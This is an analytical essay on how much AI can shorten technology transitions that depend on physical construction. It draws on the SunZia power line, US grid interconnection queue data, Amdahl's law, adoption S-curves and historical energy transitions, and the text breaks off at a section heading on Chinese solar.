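# Does AI speed up technology transitions that depend on physical construction?

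## What is a physical technology transition, and where do its years go?

A physical technology transition replaces one widely used technology with another, mostly through building, installing or replacing equipment. Examples include replacing coal plants with wind farms, petrol cars with electric cars, and gas boilers with heat pumps. Invention is part of the work, but the larger part is usually deployment, which means getting a working technology built, installed and in use at scale. Deployment often takes decades. AI systems now do much of the modelling, design and planning far faster than people can, which raises the question of how much sooner the equipment will be running. A power line in the American Southwest is a first example of where the years go.

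The line, SunZia, runs about 550 miles from a 916-turbine wind farm in New Mexico to Arizona, and much of its power travels on to California. Planning began in 2006, according to *SunZia wind and transmission project brings sustainable power to Southwest US* (Parent, Symank and Bond, 2025), written by three engineers from the firms that designed it. Construction began in September 2023, and the project was fully operational on 18 June 2026, according to the owner's announcement, *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (Pattern Energy, 2026). Building and testing took 33 months of those twenty years, or about a seventh.

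### What happened in the twenty years

Federal permitting started in 2009, according to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline from the office of the New Mexico senator, who campaigned for the line. The route crossed Bureau of Land Management land and passed close to White Sands Missile Range, where the military flies drones and missiles at very low altitude. In 2011 the Department of Defense accepted the route on condition that part of it moved north, but it withdrew its acceptance in 2012. Heinrich asked for an independent technical study in September 2013. MIT Lincoln Laboratory finished it in March 2014, and in May the two sides agreed to bury five miles of the line.

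The Bureau of Land Management approved the project in January 2015 and granted the right of way in 2016, but no construction followed. New Mexico's utility regulator dismissed the developer's application because it did not specify the line's location precisely enough. The military raised its objections again, and the developer spent late 2017 through 2019 talking to the Department of Defense about other routes. In March 2020 the developer applied to move part of the line away from the range. The Bureau's *Record of Decision* (2023) gave the second approval on 16 May 2023.

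Only about six of the 38 months in that second round were compulsory waiting. The Bureau gave the public 30 days to comment on what its environmental study should cover, and later 90 days to comment on the draft. Industrial Info Resources' *BLM advances major New Mexico-Arizona transmission project* describes a 30-day protest period after the final version and a 60-day review by the two states' governors that ran at the same time. Surveys, consultation, drafting and two revisions of the developer's own application took up much of the rest.

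And some of the delay looks like a failure to think of something. In 2013 the Bureau ruled out several routes through the Sevilleta National Wildlife Refuge because the deed to the refuge forbade commercial uses. Nobody at that stage considered whether SunZia could share the corridors of two power lines that already crossed it. The route that won approval in 2023 makes use of exactly that idea, and local conservation groups supported it. A planner with better tools might have found it a decade earlier. (Or might not have: part of the final route also runs beside a newer line, Western Spirit, which did not exist in 2013.)

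Once the approvals were in hand, construction went roughly to plan. When Pattern bought the transmission project in 2022, it expected to begin full construction in 2023, start up the line in 2025 and bring the wind farms online in early 2026, according to Utility Dive. The line went live in 2025, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026), and testing ran into the next year. On 25 March 2026, while SunZia's turbines were being tested, California's wind output broke a record that had stood for almost four years, according to Storrow (2026), in *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity*. So the physical work finished within months of a date that Pattern had set four years before. That April, Native American tribes were still in court over the line, arguing that federal regulators had not properly consulted them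 about cultural sites.

### The stages of a project

SunZia went through most of the stages that any large project goes through. The last column below gives the main ingredient of each.

| Stage | What people do in it | At SunZia | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Find out whether a technology works | Very little: wind turbines and high-voltage direct-current lines already existed | Thinking and experiment |
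| Design | Choose equipment and layout, calculate loads | More than 20 line segments, 12 offices | Thinking and writing |
| Siting and permits | Choose a place and get permission to use it | 2006 to 2023 | Waiting for other people's consent |
| Finance | Persuade lenders and investors | $11 billion, closed in December 2023 | Consent, with a lot of writing |
| Procurement | Order, make and ship the equipment | 916 turbines from two manufacturers | Physical work |
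| Construction | Prepare the site, put up the equipment | From September 2023 | Physical work |
| Testing | Switch on in steps, fix faults | 2025 to June 2026 | Physical work |
| Operation | Supply customers | From June 2026 | Physical work |

The stages overlap. For example, the financing deal closed about three months after crews had started work. The finance figure comes from Fortune's *The biggest clean energy project in U.S. history just raised $11 billion* (2023). The labels in the last column are also rough. Designing the foundations required drilling thousands of soil borings. The engineers had prototypes of the steel lattice towers built and tested before any factory began production, and laboratories in Europe, Canada and the United States tested the custom insulators. Some of the steel poles were so big that the plants' capacity limited the size of their sections. Crews put up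 nearly 2,200 towers and poles for the main line, and they could reach some stretches only by helicopter.

In project management, lead time is the time from the decision to build or order something until it is working. It depends heavily on whose decision one counts from: about twenty years from SouthWestern Power Group's first plans in 2006, but about four from Pattern's purchase. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's finish date. Shortening a step brings that date forward only if the step is on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

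Parent and colleagues put route development and permitting at 17 years and the line's design and construction at six, only two of which were spent in the field. The whole project lasted about twenty years, so roughly three years of design must have overlapped with permitting. If the developer had finished those drawings in a week, it would still have had to wait for permission to build.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in spring 2023. The developer had switched the design from alternating to direct current, so the body overseeing reliability on the western grid had to review the line's rating again. The new studies began in December 2022, and the grid body cleared the project for its next phase on 22 May 2023, six days after the Bureau's approval. If construction needed both, speeding up only the land permit would have saved no time, and speeding up only the grid study would have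 saved at most six days.

Like SunZia, other long American lines have been slow. Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues (2024), in *How Grid Projects Get Stuck*, found that three lines with different developers and different kinds of land each took roughly 15 years to reach construction. The developers of one of them, in Maine, held every state and federal permit they needed by 2021. Then voters backed a halt to construction by 60 to 40. Maine's highest court found the referendum unconstitutional a year later, but further lawsuits kept crews off the job until the summer of 2023. People in the towns along the route had complained that the company consulted them only once the plan was fixed, and that they would bear the burden of a line that served customers elsewhere, and faster paperwork would not have resolved either complaint.

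Three lines and SunZia are a small sample, and long power lines are an extreme case because they cross so many people's land. A factory on an industrial estate needs far fewer signatures, and a car buyer needs none. The split between thinking, building and waiting differs from one technology to the next, and so does the room for AI to help. (The next section puts numbers on this for power plants.)

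### From one project to a whole transition

The SunZia wind farm nearly doubled New Mexico's wind capacity, from 3,997 to 7,647 megawatts, according to *Largest wind farm in the United States slated to begin commercial operations* (Hodge, 2026), published by the US Energy Information Administration. But a national transition takes many projects, and the time it needs differs from the lead time of any one of them.

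The share of users who have adopted a new technology usually follows an S-curve over time. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as the last users adopt the technology. Most of the slow start is what researchers call the formative phase, when the technology is tried, fixed and standardised. Companies build a few units, find out what breaks, and build the next few differently. Suppliers and regulators are learning at the same time.

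In the later part of the curve, the speed at which a new technology can take over is limited by stock turnover, the replacement of existing equipment as it wears out. Suppose cars last 15 years and an equal share of them is scrapped each year. If every new car from tomorrow were electric, a little under half of the cars on the road would be electric after seven years. Halving the time it takes to develop a new model would not change that figure, unless the new model were so much better or cheaper that people gave up cars that still worked.

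So saving a year on each project can shorten the transition by more than a year, or by less. In the formative phase, projects tend to come one after another, because the designers of the second plant want to see how the first one runs. Saving a year on each of four successive plants may make the technology ready for mass production four years sooner. Later, hundreds of projects run side by side, and saving a year on each brings the adoption curve forward by about a year. If the transition is limited by how many turbines factories can make or how quickly old cars wear out, faster projects may barely speed it up.

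### What AI has done to software, and the question it raises

Software has no physical equipment to replace, and the gains from AI there are already very large. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude working at once, and the job, which covered 535,496 lines of code, took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year by hand, which makes the AI rewrite about 33 times faster in calendar time. He works for Anthropic, but even if he overstated the year threefold, the work still went more than ten times faster.

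Bun had advantages that a power line lacks. Its automated test suite makes more than a million checks, so Sumner could find out quickly and cheaply whether the new code behaved like the old. SunZia's owner needed months of testing with the real equipment switched on. Sumner also didn't need a neighbour's consent, and he merged the new code after a last round of checks.

Even so, the time it took to write the new Bun shrank more than the time until people used it. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the first big product to run on it, switched over on 17 June, 34 days after the code was finished. The general release was still pending on 8 July. Testing, security review and fixing 19 known regressions had become the slow part, even though the project involved no physical construction.

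The question is how much AI moves the date of widespread use. We can measure this by choosing a threshold, such as half of all cars on the road, and counting the months or years between when the new technology reaches it with AI's help and when it would have done so without. A hundredfold speed-up in design might move the date by a decade or by a week, depending on what else has to happen first. For a single project like SunZia, the equivalent date is when power starts to flow. If its engineers had done all their design work instantly, with the route and approvals unchanged, they could have broken ground at most about four months earlier, because construction started about four months after the Bureau's approval. Looking at the corridors through the wildlife refuge earlier might have saved years.

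## How much can faster planning and design shorten the whole?

Instant design work would have saved SunZia about four months out of twenty years. Other projects contain more work that AI can speed up, but the rest of the work still limits the gain. If AI can speed up three years of a ten-year project, the other seven years remain even if those three shrink to nothing, so the project can go at most 10/7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Amdahl's law is the general form of this calculation.

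Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a new tool make a share p of it go s times faster. The untouched share still takes 1 − p. The rest used to take p and now takes p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

The law comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a machine would help less than people hoped, because they can't share out every part of a calculation. The same sum works for any job whose steps follow one another:

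| Share of the time that the tool speeds up | Tool 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

In the 30% row, increasing the tool's speedup from 10 times to 100 times increases the speedup of the whole project from 1.37 times to only 1.42 times. Keeping the tool at 10 times but using it on another tenth of the job would increase the overall speedup to 1.56 times. So for most physical projects, how much of the job AI can work on matters more than how fast it does that work.

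Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies Amdahl's law to commercial aviation. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows the industry down, because companies would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and replace very expensive fleets. At that share, AI could make the industry at most about 1.4 times as fast. Duraisamy warns that the bottlenecks affect one another, so the shares might change once AI got good enough. For power plants, we can use the dates that grid operators record instead of guessing.

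### Power plants in the United States

A developer who wants to connect a large power plant to the American grid must file a request with the local grid operator. The project then joins an interconnection queue, the list of proposed plants waiting for the operator to study and approve their connection. The operator works out what new equipment the grid would need and how much of it the developer must pay for. The process ends in an interconnection agreement, the contract that sets the terms and costs of the connection.

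*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US federal research centre, found that the median plant finished in 2024 started operating 55 months after its request to connect to the grid. The median time from connection agreement to operation was 35 months, which leaves 20 months for the studies before the agreement, or 36% of the total. If AI made the studies ten times faster, they would take 2 months and the whole process would take 37, which is 1.49 times faster. Instant studies would reduce the total to 35 months, which is 1.57 times faster.

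The stage after the agreement used to be much shorter, at 11 months for plants finished in 2007 and 19 months for those finished in 2015. The whole process took 22 months in 2008 and 36 in 2015. By the same rough subtraction, instant studies would have halved the total time for a plant finished in 2007 or 2008. Studies have become slower since then, but about 24 of the 33 months added to the typical plant's timeline came after the agreement, so speeding up studies can now save a smaller share of the total.

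Subtracting the median time for the later stages from the median total doesn't reliably give the median time for the studies. For example, if three plants' studies took 10, 20 and 60 months and their later stages took 50, 30 and 20 months respectively, the median total is 60 months and the median for the later stages is 30. The difference is 30 months, but the median for the studies is 20.

Rand and colleagues' two medians also describe different groups of plants. They could measure the time from agreement to operation for only 1,161 of the 4,432 operating plants in their data. They had the full time from request to operation for many more, but 55% of those finished in 2024 were in Texas, which handles requests faster than most of the country.

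The speedup also depends on plant size. For plants of 20 megawatts or more, the median time from request to agreement is about 30 months. Adding the same 35 months gives a total of 65 months, so instant studies would make the whole process 1.86 times faster. The 65-month total may well be too high. Rand and colleagues found a median of 56 months from request to operation even for plants of 200 megawatts or more, although their figure covers 2010 to 2024 and so includes some quicker years.

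Waits were longer in 2025. The American Public Power Association, summarising the laboratory's July 2026 edition, gave medians of well over three years from request to agreement and more than five years from request to operation. Subtracting three years from five leaves two years between agreement and operation, which would put the ceiling at about 2.5. But the plants that signed agreements in 2025 are mostly different from those that opened that year, so this subtraction is even less reliable than the one for 2024.

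There are signs of improvement in 2026. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, which supplies the laboratory's queue data, gives a median of 4.8 years for plants finished in the first half of the year, down from 5.5 years for 2025. But in February, *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* (Zhang and Talley, 2026) used the same firm's data and put the 2025 median at 5.9 years. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 0.4 years, which is more than half the reported improvement of 0.7 years.

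A plant that joined the queue in 2021 and took 4.8 years to open would have opened in early 2026. Federal reforms of the study process took effect in most regions only in 2024, so they probably explain little of the drop. In June 2026 the trade group Advanced Energy United saw progress on the reforms but no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

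In all of these calculations, instant studies would speed up the whole process by a factor of at most about 1.5 to 2.5. The calculations are based on two incorrect assumptions, that AI could do all the work before the agreement and that it could not help with any of the work after it.

Developers' decisions take up some of the time before the agreement. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) covers the first group of projects to go through a reformed process at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The group's main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in three phases, or about 15 months in total. The group shrank from 306 projects in the first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, as developers saw their results and dropped out. Many grid operators are now adopting AI tools for the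 studies, but developers still have to decide whether to put down more money.

Much of the time after the agreement goes on contracts and permits. The typical solar plant built in California since 2018 took more than four years to open after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to delays in selling the power, getting permits and completing transmission lines. At PJM, developers with signed agreements can ask to move their deadlines. Embert (2026), in *Construction Metrics*, counted the reasons they gave from 2023 to the start of 2026: permitting accounted for 29%, supply chains for 23%, the owners of the transmission lines for 11%, and testing and getting power from the grid for 9%. The remaining 28% included land ownership, hiring contractors and construction delays.

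The 29% is a share of requests rather than of time, but suppose permits did take up 29% of the 35 months, or about 10 months. If AI eliminated all the time spent on permits and grid studies, 25 of the original 55 months would remain, and the plant would be finished 2.2 times as fast. Eliminating all of that time is a generous assumption, since permits are often slowed by objections to the project.

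### Parallel steps, queues and cancelled projects

Amdahl's law adds up the times of steps that happen one after another. Many steps in a real project overlap, so the formula can predict time savings that don't occur.

If a developer needs 24 months to get land permits and 20 months to get through the grid studies, and starts both on the same day, construction can begin after 24 months. Construction takes 18 months, so the plant opens after 42. Instant studies would save no time, because the developer would still be waiting for the permits. Applying the formula would wrongly give a 1.48-fold speedup, because it treats the three steps as 62 months of consecutive work, of which the studies are about a third. Instant permits would save only 4 months, because the grid studies would then hold up construction. Speeding up both tenfold would cut the total to 20.4 months, about half the original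 time. A tool that speeds up only one of these steps may therefore appear to have little or no effect until the other is also faster.

Other projects waiting for the same builders can also cancel the time saved by faster approval. In a simplified example that ignores how long each plant takes to build, 60 plants are waiting for approval, the grid operator approves 10 a year, and builders can complete 10 a year. The last plant gets approval after six years and opens immediately. If AI lets the operator approve 20 a year, the last plant gets approval after three years. By then builders have finished only 30 plants, so the last developer waits another three years for a builder, and the plant still opens after six years.

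PJM shows some signs of this. Jason Connell, its vice president of planning, wrote in March 2026 that plants with agreements signed since 2020 totaled 103 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), according to Power Magazine. Only 23 gigawatts had gone into service. Another 54 gigawatts needed nothing more from PJM, but many of those projects were late, and developers named permits as their greatest obstacle. By August, signed but unfinished projects totaled 51 gigawatts. According to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), state permitting and supply-chain backlogs are behind many of the delays, and developers are not building some of the projects at all.

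Meanwhile, the new capacity entering service each year fell from 4,977 megawatts in 2023 to 4,785 in 2024 and 3,017 in 2025, according to a May 2026 update by Embert. PJM had paused its review of new requests in 2022 while it worked through a backlog, and some plants that might have opened in 2025 were presumably stuck there. The decline therefore doesn't show that PJM fixed its part of the process and only moved the queue to the next stage. Builders also don't seem to have hit a fixed limit, since the capacity under construction, excluding plants already partly in service, rose from 8,220 megawatts in January 2026 to 12,669 in May. So the stock of approved projects may be drawing in more construction, whereas the example with 10 plants a year assumes that it can't.

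Better planning could also change how many projects get finished, which Amdahl's law leaves out. Most proposed plants never open. Rand and colleagues found that only 13% of the capacity developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024 (19% by number of projects), and that developers had withdrawn 77%. Even among projects with connection agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, developers had withdrawn 36%.

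Developers build about 13 of every 100 gigawatts they ask to connect. If better planning raised that to 20, the country would get 54% more new capacity from the same requests, even if no plant opened sooner. On the 2024 figures, instant studies would bring about as large a gain for a single plant. Better planning might also speed up other projects, because a developer who withdraws late can force the grid operator to redo studies for the projects that remain.

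Clean Air Task Force's *Right on Queue* attributes most withdrawals to unpredictable grid costs, permits, control of the site and other development uncertainties. AI could plausibly help with some of these. For example, a developer with a good model of the grid could estimate the cost of connecting at 50 sites before filing a request for one of them. But the completion rate can also rise without any more plants being built. Zhang and Talley describe how developers flooded the queues with speculative requests when applying was cheap. If a developer who used to file five requests to build one plant now files only the right one, the completion rate rises from 20% to 100%, but the country still gets one plant. The grid operator has four fewer studies to do, which is a much smaller benefit than four more plants.

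A larger share of proposed power plants gets built in Texas than in other grid regions. Of the capacity that requested a connection there between 2000 and 2019, 22% was operating by the end of 2024. Requests in Texas also reach an agreement in about 23 months on average, compared with about 35 months elsewhere for a similar type of connection. This is likely because the Texas grid operator connects a new plant without requiring upgrades to the wider grid, and has the plant cut its output when the lines are full. Most other operators make a new plant wait while they work out what upgrades the wider grid needs to carry its power.

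The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's summary *Grid Connection and Congestion Management* credits Texas with about 43 gigawatts of new generation between 2020 and 2024, compared with 18 in PJM, whose grid is twice as big. The committee was promoting a bill to spread the Texas approach, and Texas differs from PJM in other ways. Still, a regulator can sometimes save more time by dropping a requirement than an engineer can save by meeting it faster. The drawback in Texas is that owners sometimes can't sell all the power their plants could produce.

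### From a faster plant to a faster transition

None of these sums gives the date on which a new technology takes over. For that we need the S-curve of adoption, and the usual equation for it is the logistic curve:

share of users at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the date when the share reaches one half, and r sets how steep the curve is. While the share is small, it grows by about 28% a year if r is 0.25 and about 42% if r is 0.35.

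Along the curve, the ratio of users to non-users multiplies by e^r every year. The ratio is 1 to 99 at a 1% share and 1 to 1 at 50%, so it has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/r years, or about 4.6/r. The climb from 1% to 50% therefore takes 18.4 years with r at 0.25 and 13.1 years with r at 0.35.

AI could move the halfway date in two quite different ways. Finishing a design sooner, or getting each plant through its studies sooner, gives an earlier start. The whole curve slides to the left and keeps its shape. A cheaper design, or one that crews can install more easily, can make the curve steeper, because more people want it and builders can put up more of it each year. The table compares 20 months saved on every project with a rise in r:

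| | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| r = 0.25, with everything after the 1% mark arriving 20 months sooner | 16.7 | 25.5 |
| r = 0.35 | 13.1 | 19.4 |

In the 2024 figures, instant grid studies would save 20 months per plant. A single plant would arrive 1.57 times as fast, but the climb to one half would be only 1.10 times as fast. The savings from each plant don't accumulate, because the plants proceed at the same time.

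The gain from faster growth widens as the transition goes on, from 5.3 years at the halfway point to 7.8 years at 90%. Even a small increase in the growth rate r, from 0.25 to 0.28, brings the halfway date forward by two years, the same as starting two years earlier.

This comparison slightly understates the benefit of faster projects, because it assumes that developers begin new plants without waiting for the results of earlier ones. At the opposite extreme, they would order each round only when the previous one was running. Cutting a round from 55 months to 35 would then multiply the growth rate by 1.57, and the climb to one half would take 11.7 years instead of 18.4. Most transitions probably lie between these two cases, and closer to the second in the formative phase.

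A logistic curve with a constant r also assumes that factories and crews can keep up. Stock turnover limits the pace of change too. In a fleet of vehicles with evenly spread ages and 16-year lifetimes, replacing half the fleet takes 8 years even if every new sale switches to the new technology today.

In practice, sales switch gradually. Suppose the new technology's share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years. Those ten years replace as much of the fleet as five years at 100% would. Replacing half the fleet takes eight years at 100%, so it takes another three years, and the halfway date is year 13. Launching the first model two years earlier would bring that date forward by two years. If better designs shortened the rise in sales from ten years to five, the halfway date would come two and a half years earlier, at year 10.5.

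A growing fleet changes over faster because some new vehicles are added without waiting for old ones to wear out. If a fleet of 100 vehicles grows by three vehicles a year and all sales switch to the new technology today, that technology makes up half the fleet after about six and a half years. Electricity demand is growing in much the same way in PJM's region, where the grid operator expects an increase of up to 70 gigawatts by 2038.

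The biggest time saving would come from a vehicle so cheap to run that owners replaced their old ones early. If they scrapped vehicles at 12 years instead of 16, they would replace the oldest quarter of the fleet immediately and half of it within four years. But factories would have to deliver four years' worth of vehicles on the first day.

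## How long have past transitions taken, and what set their pace?

The adoption curves in the last section took 13 to 18 years to rise from 1% to 50% of a market, but their growth rates were assumptions. Past transitions have taken anywhere from two to eighty years to make the same rise. Researchers disagree about which end of that range to expect for a large energy transition.

### The slow view and the fast view

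The geographer Vaclav Smil has long argued that energy transitions take generations. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, summarises his evidence. Coal first supplied a quarter of the world's energy in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial coal mines opened in England. Oil reached a quarter in 1953, about 90 years after Edwin Drake drilled the first commercial well in Pennsylvania. Smil thinks large countries can't go much faster, because they have so much expensive equipment to replace. He expects the move away from fossil fuels to take generations too.

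Smil argues that transitions take generations mainly because of the amount of equipment involved. AI might speed up the engineers' analysis, but that might not shorten the transitions much. Smil's figure for how long coal took also includes several centuries before steam engines existed.

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool challenged the slow view in a 2016 article, *How long will it take?*. He collected ten transitions that reached a quarter of their market in 16 years or less. (Ontario's went the other way, from 25% coal power to none.)

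| Country | What changed | Years from 1% to 25% | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 1 | Tax cuts; the count covers new cars only |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 | A giant oilfield and fewer than 300,000 people |
| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 3 | Free stoves from the government |
| Denmark | Plants that supply both heat and power | 3 | Existing heating pipes under the streets |
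| Sweden | Efficient ballasts for office lights | 7 | The government bought the first 30,000 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 | A national programme with local builders |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 | A giant gas field |
| France | Nuclear power | 11 | A state-owned utility and standard designs |
| Canada (Ontario) | Closing coal plants | 11 | US$32 billion for other plants and the grid |
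| United States | Air conditioning | 16 | Window units that needed no building work |

Most of these transitions had little design work left to speed up. In Indonesia the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in three years. The government's work was to give each household a single-burner stove and a small, filled gas bottle, build gas terminals and withdraw the kerosene subsidy. Ontario promised to close its coal plants by 2007 and closed the last one in 2014. Better modelling might have produced a more realistic target, but the province would still have had to build the replacement plants.

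Kuwait and the Netherlands are partial exceptions, because both transitions began with the discovery of a huge oil or gas field. Geologists found the Dutch gas in 1959, deliveries began in 1964, and gas supplied half of the country's energy by 1971. A faster search might have brought all three dates forward.

### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had compared unlike things. The clearest example is Brazil, where cars that could burn either gasoline or ethanol made up 90% of new sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used on the roads. Slow replacement of existing cars causes the same delay elsewhere. When American rules brought in catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases,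 every new car had one within a year, but it took 20 years for 98% of the fleet to have one.

Sovacool also measured transitions only until they reached 25% of the market, whereas many historical studies measure to 50%. Grubler and colleagues say this halves the measured time, so they double his figures. Doubling is too large a correction for the logistic curve they use. Starting from a 1% share, the ratio of users to non-users has to grow 33-fold to reach 25% and 99-fold to reach 50%, so reaching 25% takes ln(33)/ln(99), or 76%, of the time needed to reach 50%. Without Brazil and Kuwait, which Grubler and colleagues also leave out, dividing Sovacool's figures by 0.76 gives about 4 to 21 years, while doubling them gives 6 to 32. The comparable figures for western European economies in the 20th century are 47 to 69 years, so the fast cases remain much faster after either correction.

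A better explanation for the gap is that the slow transitions involved building more. Grubler and colleagues compare the United States with the Soviet Union, two countries with about as little in common politically as one could find. The table gives the years each change took to climb from 1% to 50%:

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing tracks | 12 | 13 |
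| Improving the tracks (treated ties in the US, electrification in the USSR) | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 up to 1930, 44 afterwards |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 | 80 |

A new locomotive could use existing tracks, stations and timetables, but railway builders had to lay the tracks across land that other people were using. Using the last section's formula, the 12-year climb corresponds to a growth rate r of about 0.38, and the 80-year climb to less than 0.06.

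Several of the countries Sovacool cites also adopted a technology when it was already well developed. Danish heating companies and Dutch gas suppliers could buy equipment that other people had spent decades improving. Grubler and colleagues find that technologies generally spread faster in countries that adopt them later, though often to a smaller share of the population. Small markets also change faster than large ones. A list of fast successes leaves out the attempts that failed. Households in China and Indonesia changed their stoves quickly, but repeated programmes in India had produced nothing comparable.

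In the fast cases, people already knew how to make the product, and it fitted existing roads, pipes or kitchens. Buyers could notice the benefits, such as a cool bedroom or less smoke, and a government often paid much of the cost.

Sovacool's cases show that a country can make a large change in about a decade under those conditions, but not that a new technology can go from invention to dominating the world that quickly. Sovacool accepts that the length of a transition often depends on when one starts counting. By Smil's count, for example, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of American energy use, but its share rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925. Sovacool also suggests that future transitions could go faster because planners can now learn from earlier ones, though the measurements so far give this little support.

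### From the laboratory to wide use

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) timed 13 technologies from the first laboratory version to wide use. It counted a technology as widely used once the number in use, or the installed capacity for power plants, reached 20% of its peak. The median time was 32 years overall, 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity, and 27 years for consumer products such as televisions, phones and light bulbs.

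They also recorded when each technology first went on sale or, for power plants, when the first commercial unit began supplying the grid. These dates let us roughly apply Amdahl's law. The last column below shows how many times faster the whole process would have been if everything before the first sale had taken no time.

| Technology and country | Years before first sale | Years from first sale to wide use | Total | Greatest possible speed-up |
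|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 5 | 15 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 21 | 39 | 1.9 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 22 | 18 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants, UK | 41 | 5 | 46 | 9.2 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 | 55 | 3.1 |
| Car, United States | 23 | 46 | 69 | 1.5 |

Even these upper limits are too high, because researchers spent only some of the early years thinking. With gas plants, Britain spent at least 15 of the 41 years waiting for a rule to change. Manufacturers sold large plants of this type in Japan and France as early as 1970, but a European rule restricted the use of gas for generating power from 1975 to 1990, and Britain's first commercial plant dates from 1990.

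There was probably more room to speed up solar. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and a year later its panels were powering telephone lines in Georgia, but Germany had no commercial grid-connected solar until 1991. Better cell designs might have cut the price and attracted buyers sooner. It is hard to say how much sooner, because Gross and colleagues don't say how much of those 37 years went to design, how much to laboratory work and how much to a lack of customers.

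The sample probably makes innovation look quicker than it is, because it leaves out technologies that failed and includes several that are still growing. Cars and solar panels, for example, may reach a much higher peak later, and the date at which they passed 20% of that peak would then be later too.

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured how long 16 technologies took to go from the first repeated commercial production to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. The average was 22 years, or about 18 without the stationary steam engine, which took 85. Wind power took 15 years, cars 23 and electric bicycles 35. These figures are uncertain, because the average rises to 75 years if one takes the earliest reasonable start and the latest reasonable end for each technology.

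Newer technologies did not clearly get through this phase faster than older ones. That counts against Sovacool's suggestion that learning from past transitions could speed up later ones, although the sample predates modern AI. The phase was shorter for products that could directly replace an existing one. Unit size and initial cost didn't explain the differences in duration.

Three of the quick transitions were the oil-refining process fluid catalytic cracking (4 years), jet aircraft (7 years) and nuclear power (13 years). Grubler and colleagues link all three to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions. Governments also put many scientists and engineers to work on such problems, and the extra brainpower may well have sped up the transitions. But the buyers also accepted costs and risks that an ordinary power company would refuse.

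Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that makers of energy equipment moved to larger units only after experimenting with many small ones, often for a long time. AI could redesign a cracked turbine blade overnight, but the blade would first have to run until it cracked, unless a simulation had predicted the failure.

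### French reactors

France's shift to nuclear power was a fast transition that required very large equipment. In 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would replace imported oil with nuclear power for generating electricity. His plan called for 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000, and work on three started immediately. Sovacool reports that France built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, well short of the plan. Nuclear power rose from 10% of the electricity supply in 1978 to almost 40% in 1982.

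France had been preparing for nuclear power long before Messmer's programme. It founded its atomic energy agency in 1945 and had a research reactor running by 1948, and Gross and colleagues date its first commercial nuclear power to 1959. Because the programme came after most of the formative phase, its eight-year rise to 40% of electricity is weak evidence of how quickly a country could introduce a new kind of reactor.

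Sovacool quotes Grubler, who attributes the speed to central decision-making, stable regulation, standard designs, and a state-owned utility, EDF, with enough of its own engineers to manage the construction. Of these, AI could most plausibly reproduce that engineering capacity. A country without a utility like EDF might use AI to check drawings, plan the work and spot suppliers' mistakes, but it would still need a government able to choose a design and sites and stick with them.

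Standard designs also limit what faster design can save. If 20 reactors share one set of drawings, finishing the drawings a year early brings the first reactor forward by up to a year, and the later ones only if factories and crews are ready for them. By 1978, four years into the programme, nuclear power still supplied only a tenth of French electricity, presumably because most of the new reactors were under construction. (Reactors also took longer to build as the programme went on, for reasons that belong to the next section.)

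### Chinese solar and the advantage of small units

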